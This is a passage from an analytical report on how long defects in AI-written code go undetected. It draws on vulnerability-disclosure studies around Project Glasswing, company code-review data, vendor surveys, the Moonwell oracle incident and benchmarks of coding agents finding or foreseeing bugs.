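In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) classified the code itself rather than depending on signatures. They applied a detector to commits from 2022 to 2025 in GitHub's 1,000 most popular repositories, and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. They found AI-written code mostly in tests, documentation, refactoring and code that connects other components, while people still wrote most of the core logic. Some types of weakness were more common in the AI-written code, and nearly identical insecure passages appeared in unrelated projects.

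They also report that AI-introduced defects last longer and spread to more files when people review them only lightly. This is one of the few direct claims about how long such defects survive. It is plausible, but it is a correlation. Projects with little review probably also have less testing and fewer people looking for bugs, so defects of any origin should last longer there.

The detector is the weaker part of the study because its test compared human code written between 2008 and 2010, before AI tools existed, with code that eleven models had generated for 165 set tasks. Web and application code made up 56% of the AI samples but only 26% of the human ones. A detector could do well on this test partly by recognising older code or web code, and then mislabel a modern web page that a person wrote.

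The repeated insecure passages could eventually help with detection. Zhao points out that developers who use the same models get the same bugs, so anyone who finds one can search thousands of repositories for other copies. Once someone finds the first copy, which may take years, finding the rest may take only days, although attackers can run the same search.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The twelve launch partners included Anthropic itself, Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux Foundation. IBM announced in May that it had joined, and about 150 more organisations received access in June. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

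Mosk used the launch as a natural experiment. He compared the flaws disclosed by these 13 firms with those disclosed by 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from its models, from six months before the launch to six months after it. The model is

$$\log(1+N_{it})=\alpha_i+\delta_t+\beta\,\text{Access}_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

where $N_{it}$ is the number of flaws that firm $i$ disclosed in month $t$, $\alpha_i$ allows for permanent differences between firms, and $\delta_t$ allows for changes that affect every firm in the same month. $\text{Access}_{it}$ is 1 once a firm has the model and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is what the other terms leave unexplained. The estimate of $\beta$ was 0.784. Since $e^{0.784}$ is about 2.2, firms with access disclosed roughly 120% more flaws than they would have done if they had followed the Chinese trend. This comes to about 36 extra flaws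 per firm per month, on top of 29 before.

Other comparisons give smaller effects. The rise was about 40% relative to 26 large firms outside China, though this estimate covers only April and May because some of those firms may have gained access to Mythos in June. The estimated effect of Mythos fell to about 63% when Mosk allowed for a separate increase starting in February 2026, the month Anthropic released its public model Claude Opus 4.6. That figure may understate the effect, because some partners were already using Mythos in March.

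The study measures the combined effect of access to Mythos and any extra effort that came with it. A firm that receives a new model, a large budget for running it and a publicised mission to find flaws will probably look harder. Mosk cites a similar spike in serious flaws that Epoch AI, a research organisation, found among 21 large technology firms, but counting disclosures can't separate the effect of the model from that of the effort there either. Neither result shows how much of the gain an older model could have delivered with the same budget.

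The credits to finders also raise doubt about how much of the increase Mythos caused. The firms' own teams found about 4 of the disclosed flaws per firm per month before they had access to Mythos and 32 after. That eightfold rise is the best evidence that the model made a difference, but it accounts for only about a third of the total increase. Reports from outsiders, who had no access, roughly tripled, and the rest of the flaws had no named finder.

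### Did the search reach old flaws?

Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily reduce long latencies, since the extra ones might all be recent. Mosk couldn't see when a flaw entered a closed-source product, so he used the number of affected releases as a rough measure of age. Flaws present in more releases than the median count as long-lived. Converting his estimates into percentages gives these approximate increases relative to Chinese firms:

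| Type of flaw | Increase |
|---|---|
| All | 120% |
| Present in many releases | 80% |
| High impact | 150% |
| Memory errors | 90% |
| Confirmable by an automatic test | 130% |
| Not confirmable by any automatic test | 105% |

The estimates are too imprecise to rank the types against one another. Still, disclosures of long-lived flaws clearly rose, so the firms weren't just catching recent mistakes. The number of affected releases is a crude measure of how long a flaw has existed, because it grows far faster for a product that ships weekly than for one that ships yearly.

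Finding old flaws will also make the latency statistics look worse for a time. If a firm finds a 15-year-old flaw in 2026, the average latency of that year's discoveries goes up, much as the backlog of old Linux bugs raised Qu's figures for 2025. But the flaw would otherwise have gone undetected for longer. A falling average may therefore be a poor target for a team that has just started searching its old code.

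### The gap between vendor and public

Mosk defines the disclosure gap as the time between the reservation of a CVE number and its publication, when the vendor knows about the flaw but the public doesn't. The median gap for Glasswing firms fell from 75 days before access to 22 days after it. The gap measures time after detection, so it excludes detection latency. It can also understate how long the vendor has known about the flaw, because a vendor may wait until it has a fix before reserving the number.

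Mosk uses the gap to check whether the firms were simply releasing old reports they had held back. That would have caused a surge of flaws with long gaps. Instead, the number with gaps of more than 90 days hardly changed, while the number with shorter gaps rose sharply. This is convincing evidence that most of the additional flaws were new discoveries.

It is much weaker evidence that vendors now tell the public sooner, because the new gaps are subject to right truncation. After a surge in discoveries, the flaws that are published quickly enter the public record first, so the new gaps look shorter than they are. Suppose a firm finds 100 flaws on 1 April, publishes 40 of them within three weeks and takes 200 days to publish the other 60. At the end of September the public record contains only the first 40, and the median gap appears to be less than three weeks.

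Many slow cases are probably still to come. Anthropic reported in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within a month, most of them undisclosed. Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, and at that rate 10,000 flaws would take 21 months to disclose. The raw total rose faster, by around 1,100 a month, but at that rate they would still take nine months. The comparison is loose because the partners also searched open-source software that other people maintain.

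### From discovery to a fix that people use

The data on known flaws don't show a slowdown in fixing. Mosk examined reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to vendors. Before the launch, Glasswing vendors typically took about 110 days to fix these flaws. Afterwards they were no slower relative to other vendors, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But the programme publishes an advisory only after the vendor has shipped a fix, so flaws still waiting for a fix would be missing from the test. Linux distributions still took a median of one day after publication to pass fixes on to users.

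Delays have grown at a later stage, between an advisory's first publication and GitHub's review, when it can begin to trigger alerts. Segal and colleagues measured this wait for open-source projects that publish their advisories on GitHub. In January 2026 the median advisory waited 0.4 days; by May the median was 5.7 days, and by September it was 41.4. GitHub has said that it reviewed 1,560 advisories in May, over five times its usual monthly output, and that the volume lengthened review times. The September figure may be too low, because the data were collected on 23 September and leave out advisories that were waiting for review.

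This delay comes after the flaw is public, which makes it potentially more dangerous than an equal delay before disclosure. An attacker can read the original notice while a small company that relies on GitHub's alerts gets no warning for six weeks. Companies that follow each project's own announcements lose much less time.

Segal and colleagues set out to study the role of AI agents in fixing flaws. They searched the commits cited in 35,774 reviewed advisories for traces of agents and found them for 469 advisories, 431 of them from 2026. From July to September, the monthly share of advisories with traces was between 6% and 10%. They excluded 29 others because the apparent traces of the agent Devin came from a person with that first name. A trace shows only that an agent took part in a cited commit, which may be a test or release commit rather than the fix.

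Advisories with AI-associated fixes didn't get through GitHub's review any sooner. Their mean wait was 21.95 days, compared with 19.45 days for other advisories from the same months, and the difference was not statistically significant. Agents may save time in writing a fix, but GitHub's reviewers still have to work through the queue. Advisories from 2022 to 2025 had a longer mean wait of 35.23 days, but a few waits of several years raised that figure. The longest wait for an AI-associated fix was 91.9 days, and when the researchers capped every wait at that length, the older group's mean dropped to 8.25 days.

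Attackers seem to have made little use of the additional flaws in the Glasswing firms' products. The share of flaws exploited within a month of disclosure started at 1.4% and fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese firms, mainly because the Glasswing firms disclosed more flaws. The number of exploited flaws didn't change significantly relative to the large firms outside China, although the data could rule out only a large change. Many of the new discoveries may therefore have prevented no attacks so far. Their value depends on whether attackers would have found the same flaws later, and six months of data is too little to tell.

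### How far AI search reaches

AI tools find memory errors most easily because the program crashes or a memory checker raises an alarm, so a model can test a guess with very little effort. Mosk's examples include a flaw that Google's Big Sleep agent found in the database engine SQLite, and one that AI-written test programs found in the encryption library OpenSSL. If AI search worked only on memory errors, it would miss most long-lived mistakes.

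The Glasswing figures are more encouraging than that. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, also roughly doubled. Finding these flaws requires some understanding of what the software is supposed to do. However, the breakdown by type covers all disclosures, including the many that came from outsiders, so it doesn't prove that Mythos itself found many of these flaws.

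Money and staff probably matter as much as the type of error. Most firms in the study are very large and have security teams that can check a model's reports. Some of the benefit may have spread to other vendors, because outside researchers shifted their efforts to those vendors' code. A researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. An earlier trend may explain part of the drop, and the effect per person is small, at about one fewer Glasswing flaw every two years for the most exposed group.

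Open-source projects are also disclosing far more flaws. Segal and colleagues count 10,492 reviewed advisories in the first nine months of 2026, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the previous three years. The increase is consistent with the search for flaws now extending well beyond large companies, but also with a growing number of flaws. Using advisories to distinguish between these explanations requires knowing when the flaws entered the code.

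The search for vulnerabilities relies on tools, bounties and public records that are much less available for requirements, formal specifications and datasets. These have no memory checker, and mistakes in them usually earn no bounty and get no public identifier. Much ordinary code also lacks this support. For example, a refund function that omits customers who paid by gift card breaks no security rule, so a search for vulnerabilities could miss the error.

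## Company records and surveys of code review

Companies hold records that outsiders rarely see, including when each developer started using AI tools and who reviewed each change. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the results using 196,212 pull requests and a panel of 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

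The company, which the paper doesn't name, didn't limit spending on AI tools. By April 2026, about 90% of its pull requests had the company's internal label for AI-authored work. The average active developer opened 44 pull requests that month, up from 21 a month in early 2025.

### Who reads the code

The number of pull requests grew much faster than the number of people reviewing them, and AI reviewers took up much of the difference:

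| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| People acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

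The number of pull requests with no human review grew faster than their share, because the total also grew. Of every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it silently. But the load per reviewer doubled while the number of commented reviews stayed flat, so reviewers were probably reading each change less closely.

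AI-labeled pull requests were as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing. The company kept up mainly by letting more changes of every kind skip detailed human review.

Public repositories show a similar shift, although AI-written changes do get less review there. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub receive no review, and that AI agents dominate the reviews that happen. A few very active contributors may account for much of the gap. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the human review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI pull requests than for others, but the gap disappeared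 when results were weighted by contributor.

Teams also seem to choose which AI-written changes to review. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), projects that merge some work unreviewed skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. They skipped review for between 8% and 14% of people's changes of every type. Unreviewed tests could make other errors last longer, because a test that expects the wrong result keeps passing for as long as the code is wrong. Still, reviewing tests less often may be a sensible way to ration attention, since a bad test doesn't break the product.

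### Reverts and early fixes

He and colleagues found no sign of a fall in quality in their two measures. The first was the share of pull requests that revert an earlier one, which declined slightly across the company. They also compared each developer's work before and after adopting AI, using 113 developers who never adopted it to account for other changes over time. Reverts did not become a larger share of a developer's pull requests after adoption.

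This share can be misleadingly low when output is growing fast, because the calculation divides reverts of earlier work, when there was less output, by the current, larger total. The paper also reports that AI-labeled pull requests are much less likely to be reverts. This finding reflects how people undo changes, often with a single click, and doesn't show how often they undo AI-written ones.

The second measure was whether the author of a merged pull request opened a bug fix in the same repository within 7 or 14 days. Within 7 days, this happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labeled pull requests than after comparable ones by the same author in the same month. The overall rate was 45.5%.

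A developer who is opening more pull requests of every kind will also open more fixes, even if nothing in the earlier work was wrong, so the extra fixes alone don't show that AI-written code breaks more often. He and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with a placebo, an outcome that faulty code should not affect. They checked whether the developer opened a pull request for a new feature, and this was also more common after AI-labeled pull requests, by 4.8 points. Almost all the extra fixes could therefore come from developers being busier. He and colleagues estimate the remaining difference at 0.3 points within 7 days and 0.6 within 14, and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero.

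The placebo is a good idea, but the test is imprecise. It counts a fix for any fault in the repository, related or not, and misses fixes by anyone other than the original author. It also assumes that being busier raises fixes and features by the same amount. The reported p-value for the 7-day result implies a margin of error of about two points either way. In public repositories, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a difference in early fixes of only about 1.3 points, so the test could miss an effect of that size at this company.

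Neither comparison tests whether reduced human review lets more errors through. The whole company moved to AI review at about the same time, so the change affected AI users and non-users alike, and comparing the two groups cancels out its effect.

He and colleagues also estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Without the company's issue tracker, they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new ones. If AI tools were helping developers clear out old bugs, latencies would soon improve. But the rise would be a harmful effect of adopting the tools if the fixes were for faults in new AI-written code. Part of the rise may also come from AI tools writing clearer titles, which make fixes easier to count.

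### Why two weeks is too short

Most errors probably take longer than 14 days to surface. If developers fixed errors at a steady rate, with the 88-day median from Patel and colleagues' data, the share fixed within two weeks would be

$$1-2^{-14/88}\approx 0.10$$

If 10 of every 100 human-written pull requests and 15 of every 100 AI-written ones contained an error, developers would fix about 1.0 error per 100 human-written pull requests and 1.6 per 100 AI-written ones within 14 days. That gap is far too small for this test to detect, even though the AI-written code would have 50% more errors.

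A longer window would not have helped much yet. The share of AI-labeled pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026, so many of these pull requests were less than six months old. The study is therefore reasonable evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is all that He and colleagues claim, but it provides little evidence about errors that take months to surface.

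### A larger dataset with worse results

Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) covers 22,000 developers at many companies and reaches a much more negative conclusion. Faros, which sells software for analysing engineering work, compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, bugs per pull request by 28.7%, and merges without any review, human or AI, by 31.3%.

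The incident figure is hard to accept as stated. Faros also reports that monthly incidents rose by 57.9%. If both figures described the same teams, the number of pull requests would have to have fallen by more than half, but Faros reports that merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%. The averages may come from different sets of teams, or a few teams that started with almost no incidents may have raised one of the averages.

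The quarters of highest AI use are also usually the later ones, so other changes over the two years get counted as effects of AI. Faros published only the measures whose correlation with AI use was statistically significant, which leaves out any that stayed flat. Pull requests were 51.3% larger, and Faros has not yet checked how much of the increase in bugs and incidents this explains.

Even so, Faros's results don't contradict those of He and colleagues, who had no data on incidents. A company could have a stable revert rate and still suffer more outages.

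### What managers report

Surveys of managers mostly find that AI-written code causes trouble in production, but the companies paying for them often sell a remedy. The best known is New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026). New Relic sells observability software, which monitors programs while they run. It commissioned Hanover Research to survey 200 American technology decision-makers, all at manager level or above. In the results:

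- 94% rated AI-generated code as higher quality than human-written code.
- 78% said that production incidents had increased over the past 12 months.
- 82% had, in the report's words, "at least one production failure" tied to AI-generated code within six months.

New Relic's explanation is that AI-written code looks good in review and then fails under real use. This is plausible, and would mean that reviewers miss errors that users later find, but the survey doesn't establish it. The 82% includes everyone who reported at least one of a list of "production challenges", which covered compliance and governance issues as well as failures. The increase in incidents that 78% reported doesn't mean that each change became riskier. A company that merges three times as many pull requests, as the one in He and colleagues' study did, should expect about three times as many incidents even if its code is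 no worse than before.

New Relic also states that AI-generated code introduces about 1.7 times as many critical runtime issues as human-written code. It links that figure to a report by CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, but Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* presented it as a finding of the New Relic study.

Wording matters just as much in a survey of 213 technology leaders that the research agency TrendCandy conducted for CloudBees, which sells tools for delivering software. The press release is titled *81% of Enterprise Technology Leaders Report Production Failures from AI-Generated Code* (2026), but its text says the 81% had seen "an increase in production issues" attributable to such code. The landing page for CloudBees' *The State of Code Abundance 2026* (2026) says the same 81% had seen more production "incidents".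 A slow web page could be an issue without being an incident or a failure.

Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on a global survey from June and July 2025. Google Cloud (2025) reported that AI adoption still had "a negative relationship with software delivery stability". This is a correlation in survey answers, but Google has less reason to exaggerate the problem because it sells AI coding tools.

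None of the published results from these surveys includes detection latency. A manager who reports a failure in the past six months is giving the date of the failure, not the age of the code that caused it, which could be a week or several years. Companies could measure latency with data they already have. An incident log usually records when someone noticed a problem, and version control can often date the change that caused it. If a company also labels AI-authored pull requests, it could calculate separate latencies for AI-authored and human-authored code.

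### Incidents with dates

Few public accounts of production incidents both attribute the incident to an AI-written change and include enough dates to estimate how long the error went undetected. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) found 914 GitHub commits with messages about fixing a problem associated with AI-generated code. Tracing these commits back to the changes that introduced the problems could help provide such estimates, but only for errors that developers both found and blamed on AI.

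The case with the best-documented dates is at Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending platform. Borrowers there put up digital tokens as security, and a program called an oracle supplies the tokens' prices. One token, cbETH, was worth about 1.12 units of the cryptocurrency ether. To price it in dollars, the oracle should have multiplied that figure by the dollar price of ether. A new configuration left out the multiplication, so the oracle priced a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12.

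The configuration went live on 15 February 2026, and automated traders immediately began repaying tiny debts and seizing the tokens that secured them. Catenaa's *Moonwell oracle error triggers $1.8M bad debt* reports that Moonwell noticed within minutes and cut its limits on new deposits and borrowing in that market almost to zero. Rekt's *Moonwell* (2026) reports that the damage took four minutes and totaled $1.78 million. Correcting the price took much longer because it required a vote and a five-day waiting period (cryptonewz, 2026).

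The four minutes cover only the time from activation to detection, so the full detection latency is longer. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* traces the error to pull request 578, which a Moonwell contributor submitted with Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. The model had come out that month, so the error was probably no more than about two weeks old when Moonwell noticed it. At any time before activation, a comparison with the market price would have exposed the error, and it could have been fixed without loss.

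The AI model's share of the blame is less clear. Web3 Is Going Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the security auditor who first blamed Claude later said even senior developers could have made the same mistake. Moonwell had lost almost $3.7 million to another mispriced asset in November 2025.

Moonwell noticed quickly because the price was wrong by a factor of about 2,000. If the oracle had been off by 2%, the loss per hour would have been much smaller, but the error might have lasted for months. *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (Schneier, 2025) describes another error that was quickly noticed because its effects were obvious. A language model moving code between files changed "break" to "continue", which created an infinite loop and crashed the system. Most incidents that make the news are obvious ones like these,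 so their detection times are a poor guide to how long silent errors go undetected.

Even when a failure is obvious, its cause can be disputed. Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour outage. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon said publicly that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that in one of them an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

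If Amazon's account is right, the oldest error in that incident was in the wiki. The page could have been out of date for years without doing harm, because engineers familiar with the system would have known to ignore it. Amazon has not said when the page became outdated.

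## Experiments on catching errors at the time of writing

If the author of a change notices an error before merging it, the error never reaches users and there is no latency to measure. Repository and company records contain little evidence of this, because errors corrected during writing usually leave no trace. Experiments can measure how often authors catch errors, because the researchers know in advance what the error is.

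### A test made from old mistakes

Patel and colleagues built the most direct test from their 212 pairs of pull requests, in which the second repaired a defect from the first a median of 88 days later. The researchers gave coding agents the first task without mentioning the defect, then checked whether the agents' code had the same defect. They built the set in four steps:

1. They searched 35 popular open-source projects for pairs. Sometimes a developer had written that a bug was "broken by" an earlier pull request. Otherwise they started from changelogs, bug tickets and security advisories, and used SZZ to find the earlier change. This gave 11,609 candidates.
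2. Language models discarded pairs in which the second pull request added a feature, tidied code or reversed a policy decision, because nobody could have foreseen those as defects. They also discarded pairs where the tracing looked wrong. With some further conditions on dates and tests, 2,262 pairs remained.
3. The researchers rebuilt each project as it stood before and after both pull requests, and ran the tests. The second pull request's tests had to fail on the code as it stood just after the first, which confirmed that the defect was already there. This left 815 pairs.
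4. A language model wrote a task description for each first pull request, stating the goal without prescribing the faulty method or giving away the defect. Of the 492 pairs with a usable description, the researchers drew a balanced sample of 212.

In the Pytest case, an agent receives the program as it was before day 0 and a request to recognise virtual environments by their standard marker file. Its code must pass the original tests for that feature. To count as foresight, it must also pass the tests that developers wrote for the day 25 repair, which cover conda environments that lack the file. The agent never sees those later tests, so it would have to work out which tools create environments and whether they all write the marker file.

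Some of the pairs are probably wrong, because SZZ supplied more than 90% of the wider collection. The researchers tested their method on 376 fixes whose maintainers had named the change at fault. SZZ returned an answer for 262 of them, and 90 of those were wrong. The language models then removed 77 of the wrong answers, so about 8% of the remaining answers were wrong. In a wrong pair, the agent may be blamed for a defect that was already in the code, which would make agents look slightly worse than they are.

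### How eleven models did

On average, 60.7% of solutions completed the task and 14.8% also avoided the defect that the original developer had missed, which implies that about three-quarters of the working solutions contained that defect.

| Model | Completed the task | Completed it and avoided the defect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 92.0% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 18.4% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 80.7% | 11.3% |
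| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 74.5% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 16.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.9% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 58.5% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 21.7% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 6.1% |

At least four of these models already have successors. Qwen3.8-27B, also in the table, succeeds Qwen3.5-27B. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Newer models may well score higher, but models that completed more tasks did not reliably avoid more defects. GLM-5.3 Flash completed far more tasks than DeepSeek-V4 Flash but avoided far fewer of the defects.

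The missed defects were often easy to repair. In one task, the agent had to change the order of two operations in a Python library. The new order made the library read its input twice. Users often supplied a generator, a source of values that a program can read only once, so the second read returned nothing. All eleven models missed the problem, although the real fix was a single line that stored the values first.

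Agents also did worse on silent defects, which made up 129 of the 212. On average, they completed the task and avoided the defect in 12.5% of silent cases, compared with 18.5% of cases where the program raised an error. They completed slightly fewer of the silent tasks, but that explains little of the gap, because among working solutions roughly 21% avoided a silent defect and 29% avoided one that raised an error. Agents are therefore least likely to foresee the errors that tend to last longest after merging.

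The researchers picked these tasks because a developer had made the mistake and the project had merged it. The original developers therefore score zero by construction, so the results don't show that people would do better than agents. The selection also means that the three-quarters figure doesn't measure how often agents put defects into ordinary work.

The 88 days are also not a latency for AI-written code, because the original changes came from project histories going back to 2021, when people wrote most of the code. If a project had merged an agent's version with the same defect, the same users might have run into it about as quickly, but this is a guess and covers only defects that users did run into.

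### Noticing is harder than repairing

Patel and colleagues tested whether agents missed the defects because they couldn't repair them. They gave five of the models the second task directly, with a description of what was wrong, and the models succeeded 91.2% of the time. Without that description, the same five had completed the original task and avoided the defect 19.9% of the time.

These two numbers overstate the gap a little, because the lower one also requires the agent to finish the original task, which is usually harder than the repair. The five models finished the original task 74.5% of the time. If they had always noticed the defect, and the two kinds of success were independent, they would have done both in about 0.745 × 0.912 = 68% of cases. They did both in 20%, so most of the shortfall comes from not noticing the defect.

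The researchers tried instructing the agent to work out unstated edge cases before starting, while writing and before submitting. They also tried the built-in review commands of Claude Code and Codex, with the same agent inspecting its finished work and fixing the problems it found. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of tasks completed, and the second is the share completed without the defect.

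| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% / 18.4% | 77.8% / 24.5% | 59.9% / 17.0% |
| Look for edge cases | 82.5% / 31.6% | 75.5% / 32.5% | 44.8% / 13.7% |
| Review the finished code | 69.8% / 24.1% | 68.4% / 35.8% | 57.1% / 18.4% |
| Both | 70.3% / 32.5% | 64.6% / 35.8% | 42.5% / 14.2% |

Patel and colleagues write in their introduction that popular code-review skills did not increase foresight, but their results show an increase for all three models. For Sonnet 5, the increase was only three tasks out of 212. The edge-case instruction helped the two stronger models with little downside, but with it Sonnet 5 completed fewer tasks overall and fewer without the defect.

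Review also broke some solutions that had worked. With review, Opus 5 completed 145 tasks instead of 165, but the number of completed solutions containing the hidden defect fell from 113 to 69.

That trade-off could be well worth making if the failures are obvious. Tests for the requested feature would reveal them the same day. But the original developers wrote the tests in this experiment, and an agent that writes its own tests might break the feature and still pass them.

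### Searching without a bug report

A team could instead have agents search the repository for any errors after the code is written. Several benchmarks test this with bugs that maintainers later fixed. The scores vary a lot, mainly because agents get different amounts of help.

In *Active-SWE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) had agents review the files that the real fix had changed. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, resolving 20.0% of 400 tasks. On a subset of the tasks, it resolved 59% with the original bug report and 26% without it. GLM-5.2 was tested on two small projects with ten known bugs each. It fixed none when it reviewed the whole repository at once. When it reviewed a few files at a time, it fixed two bugs in one project and one in the other.

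*SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave agents no help. It used snapshots of 100 repositories, each taken when many known bugs were present, 4,068 in total, and told agents to find and fix as many as they could. The best of seven models, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7% of the bugs. (Patel and colleagues cite a best result of 9.5%, which seems to come from an earlier version of the benchmark.) Sol's runs cost about $7,000, or roughly $37 per bug fixed. GPT-5.6 Luna fixed about half as many for $224, or roughly $2 each.

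On 20 of the repositories, the researchers gave the agents more and more information:

| Information given | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Names of the files to fix | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Exact lines to fix | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| Exact lines, with a separate run for each bug | 39.2% | 31.3% |
| Users' bug reports, without the lines | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Bug reports and exact lines, with a separate run for each bug | 87.3% | 82.9% |

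Knowing where to look was much less useful than knowing what was wrong. Even when given the exact lines and a separate run for each bug, Sol fixed fewer than half of them. It did far better with a user's complaint and no location. This is a problem for early detection, because a team gets such a complaint only after the error has done some harm.

The researchers tried to keep only bugs that a reader could recognise from the repository itself, for instance because the code contradicts its documentation, and dropped 40% of the candidates at that stage. The remaining bugs were therefore discoverable in principle, and agents often came close to them. For 28.3% of the bugs, at least one model edited a file that the real fix had changed. In addition, 28 repairs worked partway through a run but no longer worked at the end.

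The faulty lines had gone unchanged for a median of 481 days when the snapshots were taken, and the real fixes came a median of 293 days later. These figures overstate how long a typical bug lasts, because snapshots contain a disproportionate share of long-lived bugs. A bug that survives ten years is ten times as likely to be present on a given day as one that survives one year.

### Real bugs, but not the ones people fix

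Agents that score low on these benchmarks may still be reporting real problems. Paina and colleagues took 20 repositories as they were at the start of 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents auditing a whole repository found under 1% of these bugs. Splitting each repository into small groups of files, with a separate session for each group, raised this share roughly tenfold. The best result was 20.8%, from GPT-5.6 Sol.

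That run produced 8,285 findings, and only 6.7% matched a bug that the maintainers had fixed. But a panel of language models checked samples of findings from nine models and judged about 85% to be real bugs. In one of their own checks, the researchers graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts. They agreed with the panel on 93% of the 131 findings that neither side found inconclusive.

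The agents mostly found different bugs from the ones maintainers fixed. Wrong arithmetic, bad comparisons and similar local mistakes made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Incomplete handling of inputs, such as a missing branch for a valid kind of input, made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes. Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers would leave more than two-thirds of the agents' valid findings unfixed for at least ten years. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from 18 months of fixes.

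An agent audit could therefore find small logical errors much sooner and still miss most of the bugs that users will later report. It also creates a new bottleneck, since someone has to go through thousands of findings to decide which are worth fixing. If nobody reads a finding until months after the agent reports it, the recorded detection latency will be shorter than the time the error actually went unnoticed by developers.

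### AI reviewers

AI reviewers look far better on small programs with planted bugs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), they wrongly accepted about 1% of the buggy programs, but they rejected 16% of the correct ones when they had to explain each verdict and propose a fix. If 10 of every 100 programs have a bug, a reviewer with these error rates would catch nearly all 10 and raise about 14 false alarms. More than half of its rejections would be wrong, and a developer who learns this may start ignoring them.

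Planted bugs are often easy to recognise from the code alone. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes two sets of five Python functions, with one bug in each function. One set contained textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule for century years, and Claude found all five every time. The functions in the other set broke conventions that the code didn't mention. For example, a tax function used one flat rate where the law uses brackets. Detection rates for this set ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was. The samples are tiny, but the result fits with *SWE-sweep*, where agents needed to know what the code was supposed to do.

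AI reviewers' blind spots matter more when no human reviews the same code. Duma and colleagues found that, in projects with both human-written and agent-written pull requests, agents were the only reviewers of 57.6% of the agent-written pull requests that got any review.

Adding a conventional static analyser to AI review helps somewhat. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, had four Claude models write Python programs from 26 security-related prompts and then repair them. Static-analysis warnings fell by 42% when the models received another model's review, and by 57% when they received both the review and the warnings. The 57% figure overstates the benefit, because the same two analysers were used to produce the warnings and to measure the result. Between 15% and 22% of the repairs also introduced a new kind of warning.

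### People reviewing AI-written code

The most useful measure of human review would be the share of known defects that professional developers catch in AI-written code. Good recent data on this seem to be lacking. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists controlled studies of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily) as future work.

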